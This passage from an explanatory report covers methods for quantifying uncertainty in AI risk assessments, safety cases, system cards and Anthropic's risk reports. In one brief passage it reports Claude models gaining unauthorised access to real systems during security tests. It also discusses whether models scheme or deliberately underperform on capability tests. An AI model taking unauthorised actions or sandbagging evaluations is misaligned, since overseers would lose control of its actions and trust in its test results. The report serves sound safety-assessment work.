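Expert estimates of the risk from biological weapons are even harder to check. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models had several specified capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The difference implies about 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which applied the SaferAI method to cyber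 and biological risks, judged the biological evidence too limited to support a numerical threshold.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

One objection to such figures is that they are guesses presented as measurements. An analyst can acknowledge this by giving an interval of probabilities without saying which values inside it are more likely. In the three-step example, multiplying the three low ends together, and then the three high ends, gives an overall probability between 0.004% and 2.7%, or an expected harm between $37,000 and $27 million a year. This requires no assumption about how the errors in the three estimates are related, but the interval may be too wide to guide a decision.

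Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, proposes tools from Dempster–Shafer theory, which keeps evidence for a claim separate from evidence against it. His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star depends on which question you ask:

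- *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a star. One of the six sides certainly has one, so Belief is 1/6.
- *Plausibility* is whatever the evidence against a star leaves open. Four sides could have one, so Plausibility is 4/6.
- A probability estimated from the three visible sides is 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance. Lohn records an expert's view of a catastrophe as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Then

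Belief = C, Plausibility = 1 − N, probability = C / (C + N)

An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] and another with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give a probability of 25%. The first has no ignorance and thinks the evidence mostly rules out a catastrophe, while the second has almost no evidence either way. The second expert's probability depends on the chosen conversion, however, and would be about 50% if the ignorance were split equally between the two outcomes.

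Lohn uses the triplets to examine a study in which sceptics put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. The two groups could have the same Belief in extinction, 0.0005, if the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the evidence against extinction and how much remains unknown. Nobody asked the groups for triplets, so this is only a possibility. Lohn recommends asking experts for the probability and also how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

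Analysts can combine triplets from several experts, but the result depends on the rule they use. If two experts give the triplets [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], multiplying their certainties gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief becomes 0.03/0.71 = 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the square roots of the two experts' numbers and rescales the results, giving a compromise between their views.

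The table also shows the result if the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable. The analyst then multiplies the certainties by 0.3 and assigns the remaining 0.7 to ignorance.

| Method | Belief and Plausibility, experts taken at their word | Belief and Plausibility, experts 30% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.04 and 0.04 | 0.08 and 0.58 |
| Yager's rule | 0.03 and 0.32 | 0.08 and 0.59 |
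| Logarithmic pooling | 0.17 and 0.17 | 0.05 and 0.75 |

Dempster's rule gives a lower figure than either expert did, because it treats them as independent sources that both provide evidence against a catastrophe. If the experts had read the same articles, pooling their estimates would be more appropriate. For this reason, Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on the probability.

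Dempster's rule can also give absurd results when experts disagree strongly. In a variant of an example made famous by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one expert is 99% sure that a fault in the training data caused a failure and assigns the remaining 1% to a judge error. Another is 99% sure that the cause was a hidden trigger and also assigns the remaining 1% to a judge error. Combining their views with the rule makes the judge error certain, because it is the only explanation that neither expert ruled out.

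Lohn accepts that the choice of rule is a serious weakness and that experts may be no better at estimating Belief than probability. He recommends the tools mainly for describing and communicating uncertainty. His argument is strongest for unprecedented catastrophes, and he considers cyber intrusions common enough that probability is often appropriate. The brief therefore gives little reason to reject the SaferAI models for using probability.

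### Numbers that others can check

Defenders of risk models reply that putting explicit numbers on risk makes assumptions easier to see than vague words do. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online article, cites WASH-1400, a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. Critics attacked the study, and the nuclear regulator partly rejected it in 1979. But because the study stated its data and assumptions, reviewers could challenge specific parts of it, and the method later improved.

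The same openness makes it easy to criticise the AI risk models. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one of the modellers acknowledges that they treat all parameters as independent. For example, more criminals would probably attempt an attack once it became profitable, but the models leave this out. Copulas, functions that link several distributions without changing any of them individually, could represent such connections. The modellers did not use them because experts would have had to estimate more numbers.

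Analysts can also revise explicit estimates when they get new evidence. Suppose investigators observe 1,000 real attacks of the kind in the three-step example and none succeeds. That result is about 700 times as probable at a success rate of 0.015%, the bottom of the analyst's range, as at 0.67%, the top, so the analyst should lower the top of the range. Murray and colleagues say that a risk model's estimates also need review if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise follows.

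This kind of correction works best for frequent, visible harms. Even for cybercrime, it is hard to tell how much of a change in damage is due to AI, because AI capabilities and attack trends change at the same time. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there may be no useful feedback until it happens.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now, and suggest using the estimates to compare risks and set priorities. In the three-step example, learning the exact probability of one step alone would reduce the overall uncertainty from a factor of 6.7 either way to a factor of 4.7. If the errors all went the same way, the reduction would be from a factor of 27 to a factor of 9. A developer can study the first step directly by measuring how often skilled attackers get past the safeguards, but needs evidence from outside the laboratory for the other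 two.

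## How much confidence a safety case deserves

A developer deciding whether to release a system has to combine test results, forecasts and risk estimates into a single judgement. A safety case sets out that judgement as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

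A common notation divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Claims are statements about the system or its use, evidence is the data, and arguments explain why the evidence supports a claim or why several smaller claims establish a larger one. For the model that gave 1,000 clean answers, a small part of the case might look like this:

- Claim: the model fails on fewer than 0.5% of real prompts.
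- Evidence: 1,000 answers without a failure, a check of the judge, and a comparison of the test prompts with real ones.
- Argument: the test puts the failure rate below 0.30% with 95% confidence, and the result carries over because the test prompts resemble real use.

The top claim of a safety case is usually a plain statement, such as "deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out that developers can rarely make such a claim without reservation, so decision-makers need to know how much confidence it deserves. Confidence here means a degree of belief in the claim, expressed as a probability. The same evidence justifies more confidence in a modest claim than in a sweeping one.

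### The chance that the argument is wrong

Confidence in an argument is different from the failure rate the argument is about. Barrett and colleagues use a weather forecast as an analogy. If a forecaster predicts a sunny day and such predictions have been right 95% of the time, that figure measures the forecaster's reliability, not the weather.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine the two quantities in one formula:

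R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_flawed

Here P_ok is the probability that the argument is correct, R_ok is the risk if it is, and R_flawed is the risk one would assume without the argument. Suppose a developer argues that a model fails once in a million uses, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw. Without the argument, the developer would expect one failure in 1,000 uses. The overall expected failure rate is

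0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000011

The total is 11 times the claimed rate, and 91% of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Lowering the claimed rate to one in a billion would reduce the total only from 11 to 10 in a million, while lowering the chance of a flaw to 0.1% would reduce it to 2 in a million. The total also depends heavily on R_flawed, which is hard to estimate. If R_flawed were one in 100, the total would be about 100 times the claimed rate.

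### The steps of Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases for safety-critical systems in general. The assessor first checks the logic and the evidence, then searches for objections, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and only then estimates confidence numerically.

Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a published template for arguing that a model cannot give attackers significant help with cyberattacks. Their expanded version includes the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The supporting claims allow one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for shutting the model down. These add up to seven, but the conclusion follows only if no time passes between the steps. Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to state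 that condition as a separate claim, so that reviewers can challenge it.

The assessor weighs evidence using confirmation measures, which show how much the evidence changed confidence in a claim. Confidence may be high after a test only because it was already high before. In the table, C is the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability and E is a test that doesn't find it.

| | Weak test, confident assessor | Strong test, undecided assessor |
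|---|---|---|
| Confidence before the test, P(C) | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of E if the model lacks the capability | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of E if the model has it | 90% | 10% |
| Confidence after the test, P(C given E) | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Eells's measure: P(C given E) − P(C) | 0.005 | 0.405 |
| Keynes's measure: ln[P(C given E) / P(C)] | 0.005 | 0.59 |
| Good's measure: ln[P(E given C) / P(E given not C)] | 0.05 | 2.25 |

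Both assessors end up equally confident, but only the second has learned much from the test. Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it doesn't depend on the assessor's initial belief. Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for how much weight is enough, so assessors must choose one to suit the risk.

Objections that could overturn part of the case are called defeaters. Against the claim about the 1,000 clean answers, they could take three forms:

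- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as live data with a 1% failure rate.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for example because the judge misses half of all failures.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. The test result may be correct but say little about real use, because real prompts are different.

Until the assessor resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that claim. Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders help search for defeaters, because people who build a case for their own system want the case to succeed.

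The assessor must show that each remaining doubt poses little risk, given how likely it is to matter and the worst it could lead to, and that all the doubts together are tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of warnings from a code-checking program that people have to review by hand. Ten warnings might be acceptable, but not 100. Barrett and colleagues found this step difficult in the cyber case, which relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack. If the monitoring might be too slow, the assessor has to estimate the damage from attacks that nobody has thought of.

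### Numerical confidence in the cyber case

Barrett and colleagues then tried to calculate a confidence for the seven-day claim. It rests on seven components: three claims with their evidence, and four supporting conditions. If all seven must hold and are independent, their probabilities multiply, so 95% confidence in the whole requires

0.95^(1/7) = 99.3%

in each component. A full safety case has many more parts. With 50 parts at 99.3% each, the product is 70%. With the more modest values that the researchers chose for illustration, the result for the seven-day claim was about 20%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts and makes no assumption about independence, gave zero.

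The inputs were also hard to justify. Testing the model can't settle whether executives would shut down a profitable model within a day, because that is a forecast about people. The researchers tried using 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini as a panel of simulated experts. The panel gave seven of eight known defeaters a 62% to 73% chance of holding up, and the other a 19% chance. Ten repeat runs gave similar answers, but the experts in those runs were also copies of the same model.

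The researchers concluded that credible numbers were very difficult to get, but that trying to produce them can improve a safety case. To make the attempt, the developer has to state hidden conditions, and doing so helps the developer decide which defeaters to investigate first. The researchers suggest starting with those that are likely to prove valid, easy to check or likely to require large changes.

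Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use. Both calculations give low values for almost any large argument, and the value drops further when a developer splits one vague step into several careful ones. Multiplication is still correct for the seven-day claim, because each step depends on the one before and the estimates already allow for that dependence.

### When two pieces of evidence share a flaw

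A second test can add much less than it seems to. Suppose a developer is 50% confident that a model lacks a dangerous capability and runs two tests, neither of which finds it. A model without the capability always gets a clean result, and each test misses a capable model 10% of the time. In general,

new odds = old odds × P(E₁ given C) / P(E₁ given not C) × P(E₂ given C and E₁) / P(E₂ given not C and E₁)

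The first clean result raises the odds from 1:1 to 10:1, or 91% confidence. If the tests' misses are independent, the second raises them to 100:1, or 99%.

Now suppose that half of each test's misses have a common cause. There is a 5% chance that both tests leave out a tool that the model needs in order to show the capability, in which case both will miss it. Otherwise each test misses a capable model 5.26% of the time, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. The probability that both tests miss a capable model is

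0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² = 0.0526

The odds after both tests are therefore 1/0.0526, or 19:1, and the confidence is 95%. The second test multiplied the odds by 1.9 instead of 10.

| Clean tests | Confidence if misses are independent | Confidence if the tests share the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| 10 | Above 99.99% | 95.2% |

With the shared flaw, no number of similar tests can raise the odds above 20:1. Different kinds of evidence, such as a test with other tools and another judge, would help more. Running the existing tests on a model known to have the capability could also expose the missing tool, but it would not detect deliberate underperformance by the new model.

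### The review of Google DeepMind's case

Outside reviewers found that dependent evidence was one of the main problems in a published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. They reasoned that this would require exceptional stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation, and their tests suggested that it had neither. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team of six spent about four person-months examining the argument with Assurance 2.0.

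For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They answered in words, on a five-point scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability that matters | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
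| The model lacks the ability | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The broad claim in the last row requires the tests to have construct validity, meaning that they measure the capability they are meant to measure. A model could fail a test of situational awareness because it is bad at using tools or gives up too early. It could also gain awareness in real use from stored memories or long interactions, which the tests mostly left out. Lack of ability is therefore only one of several possible explanations for the poor results.

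Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model without the ability fails a test 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail it 10% of the time, a failure favours the claim of inability by 9.5 to 1. If a model with the ability would fail half the time for reasons other than inability, the ratio falls to 1.9 to 1. The evidence better supported a claim about behaviour on the tests themselves because such a claim does not depend on why the model failed.

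Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness followed the same pattern, so the reviewers counted the set as about three distinct tests. They also objected that Google DeepMind had acknowledged several doubts, including whether the model had deliberately underperformed, but had not estimated the resulting risk or explained why it was acceptable. The reviewers say that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take about three billion independent trials without a failure, so more testing of the same kind could not provide enough evidence.

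The reviewers considered reporting likelihood ratios but decided against it. The probabilities would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and no formula for combining results could resolve the main disagreements, which were about what the tests measured. The two people who weighed the evidence said the exercise made them examine it from different angles, but its outputs were "not directly useful".

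Some features of the review probably made it harsher. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's opposite bias. They also held the case to the standard for a release decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one. Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped create the method they applied. None of this affects the point about the nine similar tests, which anyone can check against the published case.

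### Ways of combining confidence

In Bloomfield and Rushby's newer approach, the calculation depends on how the supporting claims relate to one another. The table uses confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 in three supporting claims.

| How the three claims support the main claim | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All must hold, dependence unknown | At least 0.55 |
| All must hold, independent | 0.61 |
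| All must hold, and each makes the next more likely | 0.76 |
| Each covers an equal share of the hazards | 0.85 |
| Each addresses the whole claim, but they remove the same doubts | 0.90 |
| Each addresses the whole claim, and their doubts are independent | 0.997 |

The same three estimates can therefore leave a doubt of 45% or 0.3%, depending on how they are assumed to be related. An assessor who reports a combined figure without stating that assumption has left out the most important part of the calculation.

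The new rules can also mislead. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. The assessor is only 90% sure that they are sufficiently independent, and multiplying 99.5% by 90% gives 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. But even if the two methods overlapped completely, testing would still justify 95%. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives about 99%.

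For more complicated relationships, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network. In an illustrative example, their network gave faulty software a 33% chance of passing its tests. The main weakness was the standard used to decide whether each test result was correct, which has the same role as the judge in an AI evaluation. Requiring evidence that the specification was testable made this standard more reliable and reduced the figure to 13%. They say they made up the probabilities, so the example shows only how a network can help find a weak point.

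They reject belief functions, such as those of Dempster–Shafer theory, for this purpose. In their view, using these methods means trying to assess the logic, the objections and the strength of the argument all at once.

Qualitative methods avoid false precision, but readers may understand the same words differently. Diemert and Weber's Certus method gives its words fixed meanings. Assessors choose one of nine levels, from "reject" to "certain", and write rules for combining them, such as taking the lowest level among the supporting claims.

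*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates how much work it would take to apply three of these methods to an argument with about 350 parts.

| Method | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case | Decisions, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 | 10,141 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 | 971 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 735 | 26 | 1,716 |

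The authors estimated these times by intuition, assuming five minutes for each judgement about a piece of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how to combine claims. Dempster–Shafer takes longest mainly because it requires two judgements for each piece of evidence. If the second judgement took no extra time, the method's total would be about 15 hours. Five minutes looks far too short for disputed evidence, given that the review of Google DeepMind's case took months.

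### The case for and against numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that numbers help people compare arguments, find weak steps and decide where more evidence is worth gathering. Words can be ambiguous, as when officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. But numbers can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on risk estimates that were too low while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. They say assessors should calculate confidence only after the argument has passed the checks of its logic and its defeaters.

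Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, examined 12 methods for calculating confidence and showed that these methods could give implausible results. In one of their examples, a main claim has 20 supporting claims, one of them very doubtful, but it keeps a high score because the other 19 dominate the average. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would reject such an argument before calculating anything. This works for a clearly unsupported claim, but a moderately doubtful one could pass the first check and then barely lower the average.

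A more basic objection is that nobody has shown these numbers are calibrated. Graydon and Holloway found that the inventors of such methods usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them in experiments or on historical cases. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety case practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one positively. Until someone checks the numbers against how systems turned out, they are most useful for showing how much the conclusion would change if one assumption were wrong.

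Feakins and colleagues also expect many quantitative methods to struggle with advanced AI, though their example is mathematical proof about neural networks, not confidence scores. They mainly criticise AI safety cases for usually arguing that a finished system is safe because tests found no serious problem. Aircraft makers' safety cases rely on engineering decisions made throughout development as well as on tests. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to do the same, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and to record who accepts the remaining risk.

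Combining different kinds of evidence would also reduce the problem of shared flaws. If a developer removes instructions for making weapons from the training data, a mistake by the test's judge does not weaken the evidence that this removal provides. Another 1,000 answers marked clean by the same judge would be subject to the same blind spot.

A more complete safety case is still of little use to people who don't understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce a coherent case that nobody involved fully understands. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, predict what would follow from it and say what would change their minds. They have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone.

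## Reporting uncertainty to the people who decide

The people who approve a release rarely read the full analysis. They see a number, a range or a word, and each leaves something out. The table shows what the developer with 1,000 clean answers could tell them.

| Form | What the developer reports | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | The failure rate was 0% | The size of the test |
| Error bar from the usual formula | 0% ± 0% | That the formula breaks down at zero |
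| Upper bound | Below 0.30%, with 95% confidence | Which rates below the bound are more probable |
| Full distribution | A 37% chance that the rate is above 0.1% | The prior, which here is uniform |
| Verbal level | The risk is very low | The number behind the words, if there is one |
| Stated confidence | We are fairly confident that the model is safe | What counts as safe, and how often such statements prove right |

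All six also leave out judge errors and the difference between the test and real use, unless the developer adds them.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an average can hide the risk of unfair hiring. By a common legal standard, hiring is unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. If two hiring tools both average 85% on this measure, the one with more variable results can be over 60% more likely to fall below 80%. In the hiring studies that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 75% of the results had no estimate of variability.

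### How people read words for probability

In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines its probability words numerically. "Unlikely" means a probability of 0 to 33%, "very unlikely" 0 to 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0 to 1%. A separate scale describes confidence in the evidence. Readers still don't follow the definitions closely. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, tested members of the public in 24 countries, who took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word reduced the problem.

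A report that uses words such as "very unlikely" needs to give the numerical range in the same sentence. In *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues gave 924 people statements that used the American intelligence agencies' scale of probability words. On average, 32% of interpretations matched the scale when the statements had no numbers, and 66% did when the numbers followed each word in brackets. Putting the numbers in a table one click away helped little. Official definitions also differ, so "very unlikely" means 5% to 20% on that scale but not on every other.

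Neither scale suits catastrophic risks. The IPCC would call a 1% chance "exceptionally unlikely", but few people would accept a 1% chance of a disaster that kills millions. A scale for such risks needs levels that differ by powers of ten, such as "very low (below 1 in 10,000 a year)".

Wilson and colleagues suggest giving a range of probabilities with a rating of the knowledge behind it. An evaluator might put the chance of a harmful error at 25% to 50% and rate the supporting knowledge as weak. Even a careful assessment may have little data, so a "weak" rating isn't a criticism of the evaluator's work.

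### What system cards include

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited about 102,000 results that developers, leaderboards and independent testers had published for 5,816 models. Of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The temperature was missing from 93.9%, although it can change a failure rate more than tenfold.

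For 180 pairs of models and benchmarks with results from both the developer and an outsider, developers reported none of the basic test settings, while outsiders reported 16.6% of them. Only 1.8% of all pairs had results from more than one party. The audit covers benchmarks of every kind, and independent results were more common for safety benchmarks than for agent benchmarks.

System cards differ in which results they report with an interval. OpenAI's card for o3-mini (2025) gave 95% intervals for tests of dangerous capabilities but none for its scores on disallowed content. OpenAI calculated the intervals by resampling the model's attempts at each problem, and warned that this left out variation between problems. The intervals therefore apply only to the problems in those tests.

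Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) gave a margin of error for the share of harmless answers. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) reported content safety as percentage changes from the previous model, without the failure rates themselves, so readers can't tell whether failures are common or rare. None of these figures accounts for the judge's errors or for differences between the test and real use.

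### "Very low" and "low" in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which combine test results, safeguards and arguments into an overall rating. In its safety policy, Anthropic says these reports "quantify risk", but it gives the headline ratings in words.

The first was a pilot on Claude Opus 4. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated as "very low" the risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They called the document a risk report instead of a safety case because they weren't arguing that the risk met a level set beforehand.

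| Model | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Claude Mythos 5, in its system card | Very low |
| Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", August 2026 | Low |

In its update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept the risk label "very low" although the risk had risen, so a reader who saw only the label would have missed the increase. It disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it judged tolerable for that model but not for much more capable ones. In the summary of the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic originally described the risk as "low", then corrected this to "very low" in June 2026 to match the main text. Neither term was defined, so a reader could not have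 worked out which was wrong.

In August Anthropic raised the rating to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its arguments would probably still support "very low" and chose the more conservative rating because it was less certain. The change therefore reflects greater uncertainty more than a higher best estimate. The IPCC's separate scale for confidence is useful because a single word can't convey both an estimate and how certain it is.

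Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The original count was only a lower limit, because the search could miss cases. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

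Verbal ratings are also hard to combine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the August rating with eight main claims, including one that unknown, severe misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". The argument multiplies the probability of each kind of misalignment by the expected harm and by the share of harm that safeguards would not prevent, then adds the results. If "low" means anything from 1% to 10%, the product of two "low" factors could range from 0.01% to 1%.

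Adding risks together causes a different problem, because the total can't be smaller than any of its parts. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that one claim rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". If "low" means the same thing throughout, the overall risk could not have been "very low", whatever the other claims established.

A rating can also leave out a source of risk because nobody listed it. Anthropic's first full Risk Report, in February 2026, rated the risk from weapons as "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later found it had not considered its platforms for collecting human feedback, and raised the rating to "low". Its staff reviewed 62 selected conversations and 30 randomly chosen transcripts of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad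 behaviour), and found no clearly concerning misuse. Finding none in 30 random transcripts gives a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the share of such transcripts with misuse, so the random sample alone provides little reassurance.

### What METR's reviews found

METR's reviews of these reports assess separately whether the rating is right and whether the published evidence supports it. On Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found several subclaims weak. Its main objection was that evaluation awareness might have made Anthropic's alignment tests less sensitive. METR was also more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, evidence that Anthropic did not have when it decided to release the model.

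METR's review of the February report's section on automated research was more critical. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but judged the evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. The report used a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Readers also need to know what access a reviewer had. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they worked only from the internal version of the August report and that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

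The clearest dispute about reported uncertainty is over how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's own research. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made this work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

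METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, so reporting only the interval would have left out some of the lower estimates. The 1.9 figure includes the effects of causes other than AI, although METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

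Outsiders can check little of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

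### Making reports easier to check

Reuel and colleagues propose a shared record called the Evaluation Card, which combines information about the benchmark, the model and the test run. Software fills in what it can from public sources and shows whether someone could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether results from different sources are comparable. Researchers can see each missing setting, while other readers see a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

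The comparability flag appears when two scores differ by more than 5%, regardless of sample size, which is a weakness for safety results. If this means five percentage points, two samples of 100 independent answers from a model with a 50% failure rate would trigger it about 44% of the time by chance. Failure rates of 0.1% and 1% would never trigger it, although one is ten times the other. Comparing the intervals would handle both cases better.

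Developers can also state which claim each result supports. The developer with 1,000 clean answers might write:

- Claim: with one attempt per prompt and default settings, the model fails on fewer than 0.5% of prompts from the test's source.
- Result: the judge flagged none of 1,000 answers, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.30%, or 0.33% if the judge catches 90% of failures.
- Not tested: repeated attempts, other kinds of prompts, and behaviour when the model believes it is in real use.

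A reader can then see that the result doesn't support a claim such as "the model is safe for children", which would have to be tested with different prompts and a different definition of failure.

Forecasts are the easiest claims to check. OpenAI, for example, compared frozen forecasts with live traffic. With a uniform prior, 1,000 answers without a failure imply a 95% chance of at most 31 failures in the next 10,000. The developer could publish that limit before release, along with the judge and the definition of failure. If 60 of the 10,000 live answers failed, the developer would have to find out why the forecast was wrong. One successful forecast is weak evidence of calibration, but if the forecasts are well calibrated, failures should exceed the limit in about one of 20 releases. Publishing forecasts in advance is still rare. In the audit by Reuel and colleagues, the field for a link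 to a preregistered plan was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

### Putting uncertainty into a release rule

Suppose the developer's limit is a failure rate of 0.1%, and it releases a model if the rate estimated from the test is no higher than the limit. In a test of 1,000 answers, this rule allows at most one failure. A model with a true rate of 0.2%, twice the limit, would pass 41% of the time.

This rule also creates an incentive to run small tests. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing a 100-prompt test, which allows no failures, but a 0.05% chance of passing a 1,000-prompt test.

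A rule based on the 95% upper bound removes that incentive. The 1,000 clean answers give a bound of 0.30%, so the model doesn't pass. By the earlier calculation, the developer needs 2,995 clean answers, and even a model with a tenth of the permitted failure rate would fail at least once in that many answers about a quarter of the time.

The choice of 95% carries a hidden judgement about costs. Let R be the cost of releasing a model above the limit, and D the cost of delaying one below it. Releasing has the lower expected cost if

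P(rate above the limit) < D / (R + D)

With a uniform prior, the number of clean answers needed depends on the two costs as follows.

| Cost of a wrong release, relative to a wrong delay | Highest acceptable chance of being above 0.1% | Clean answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 692 |
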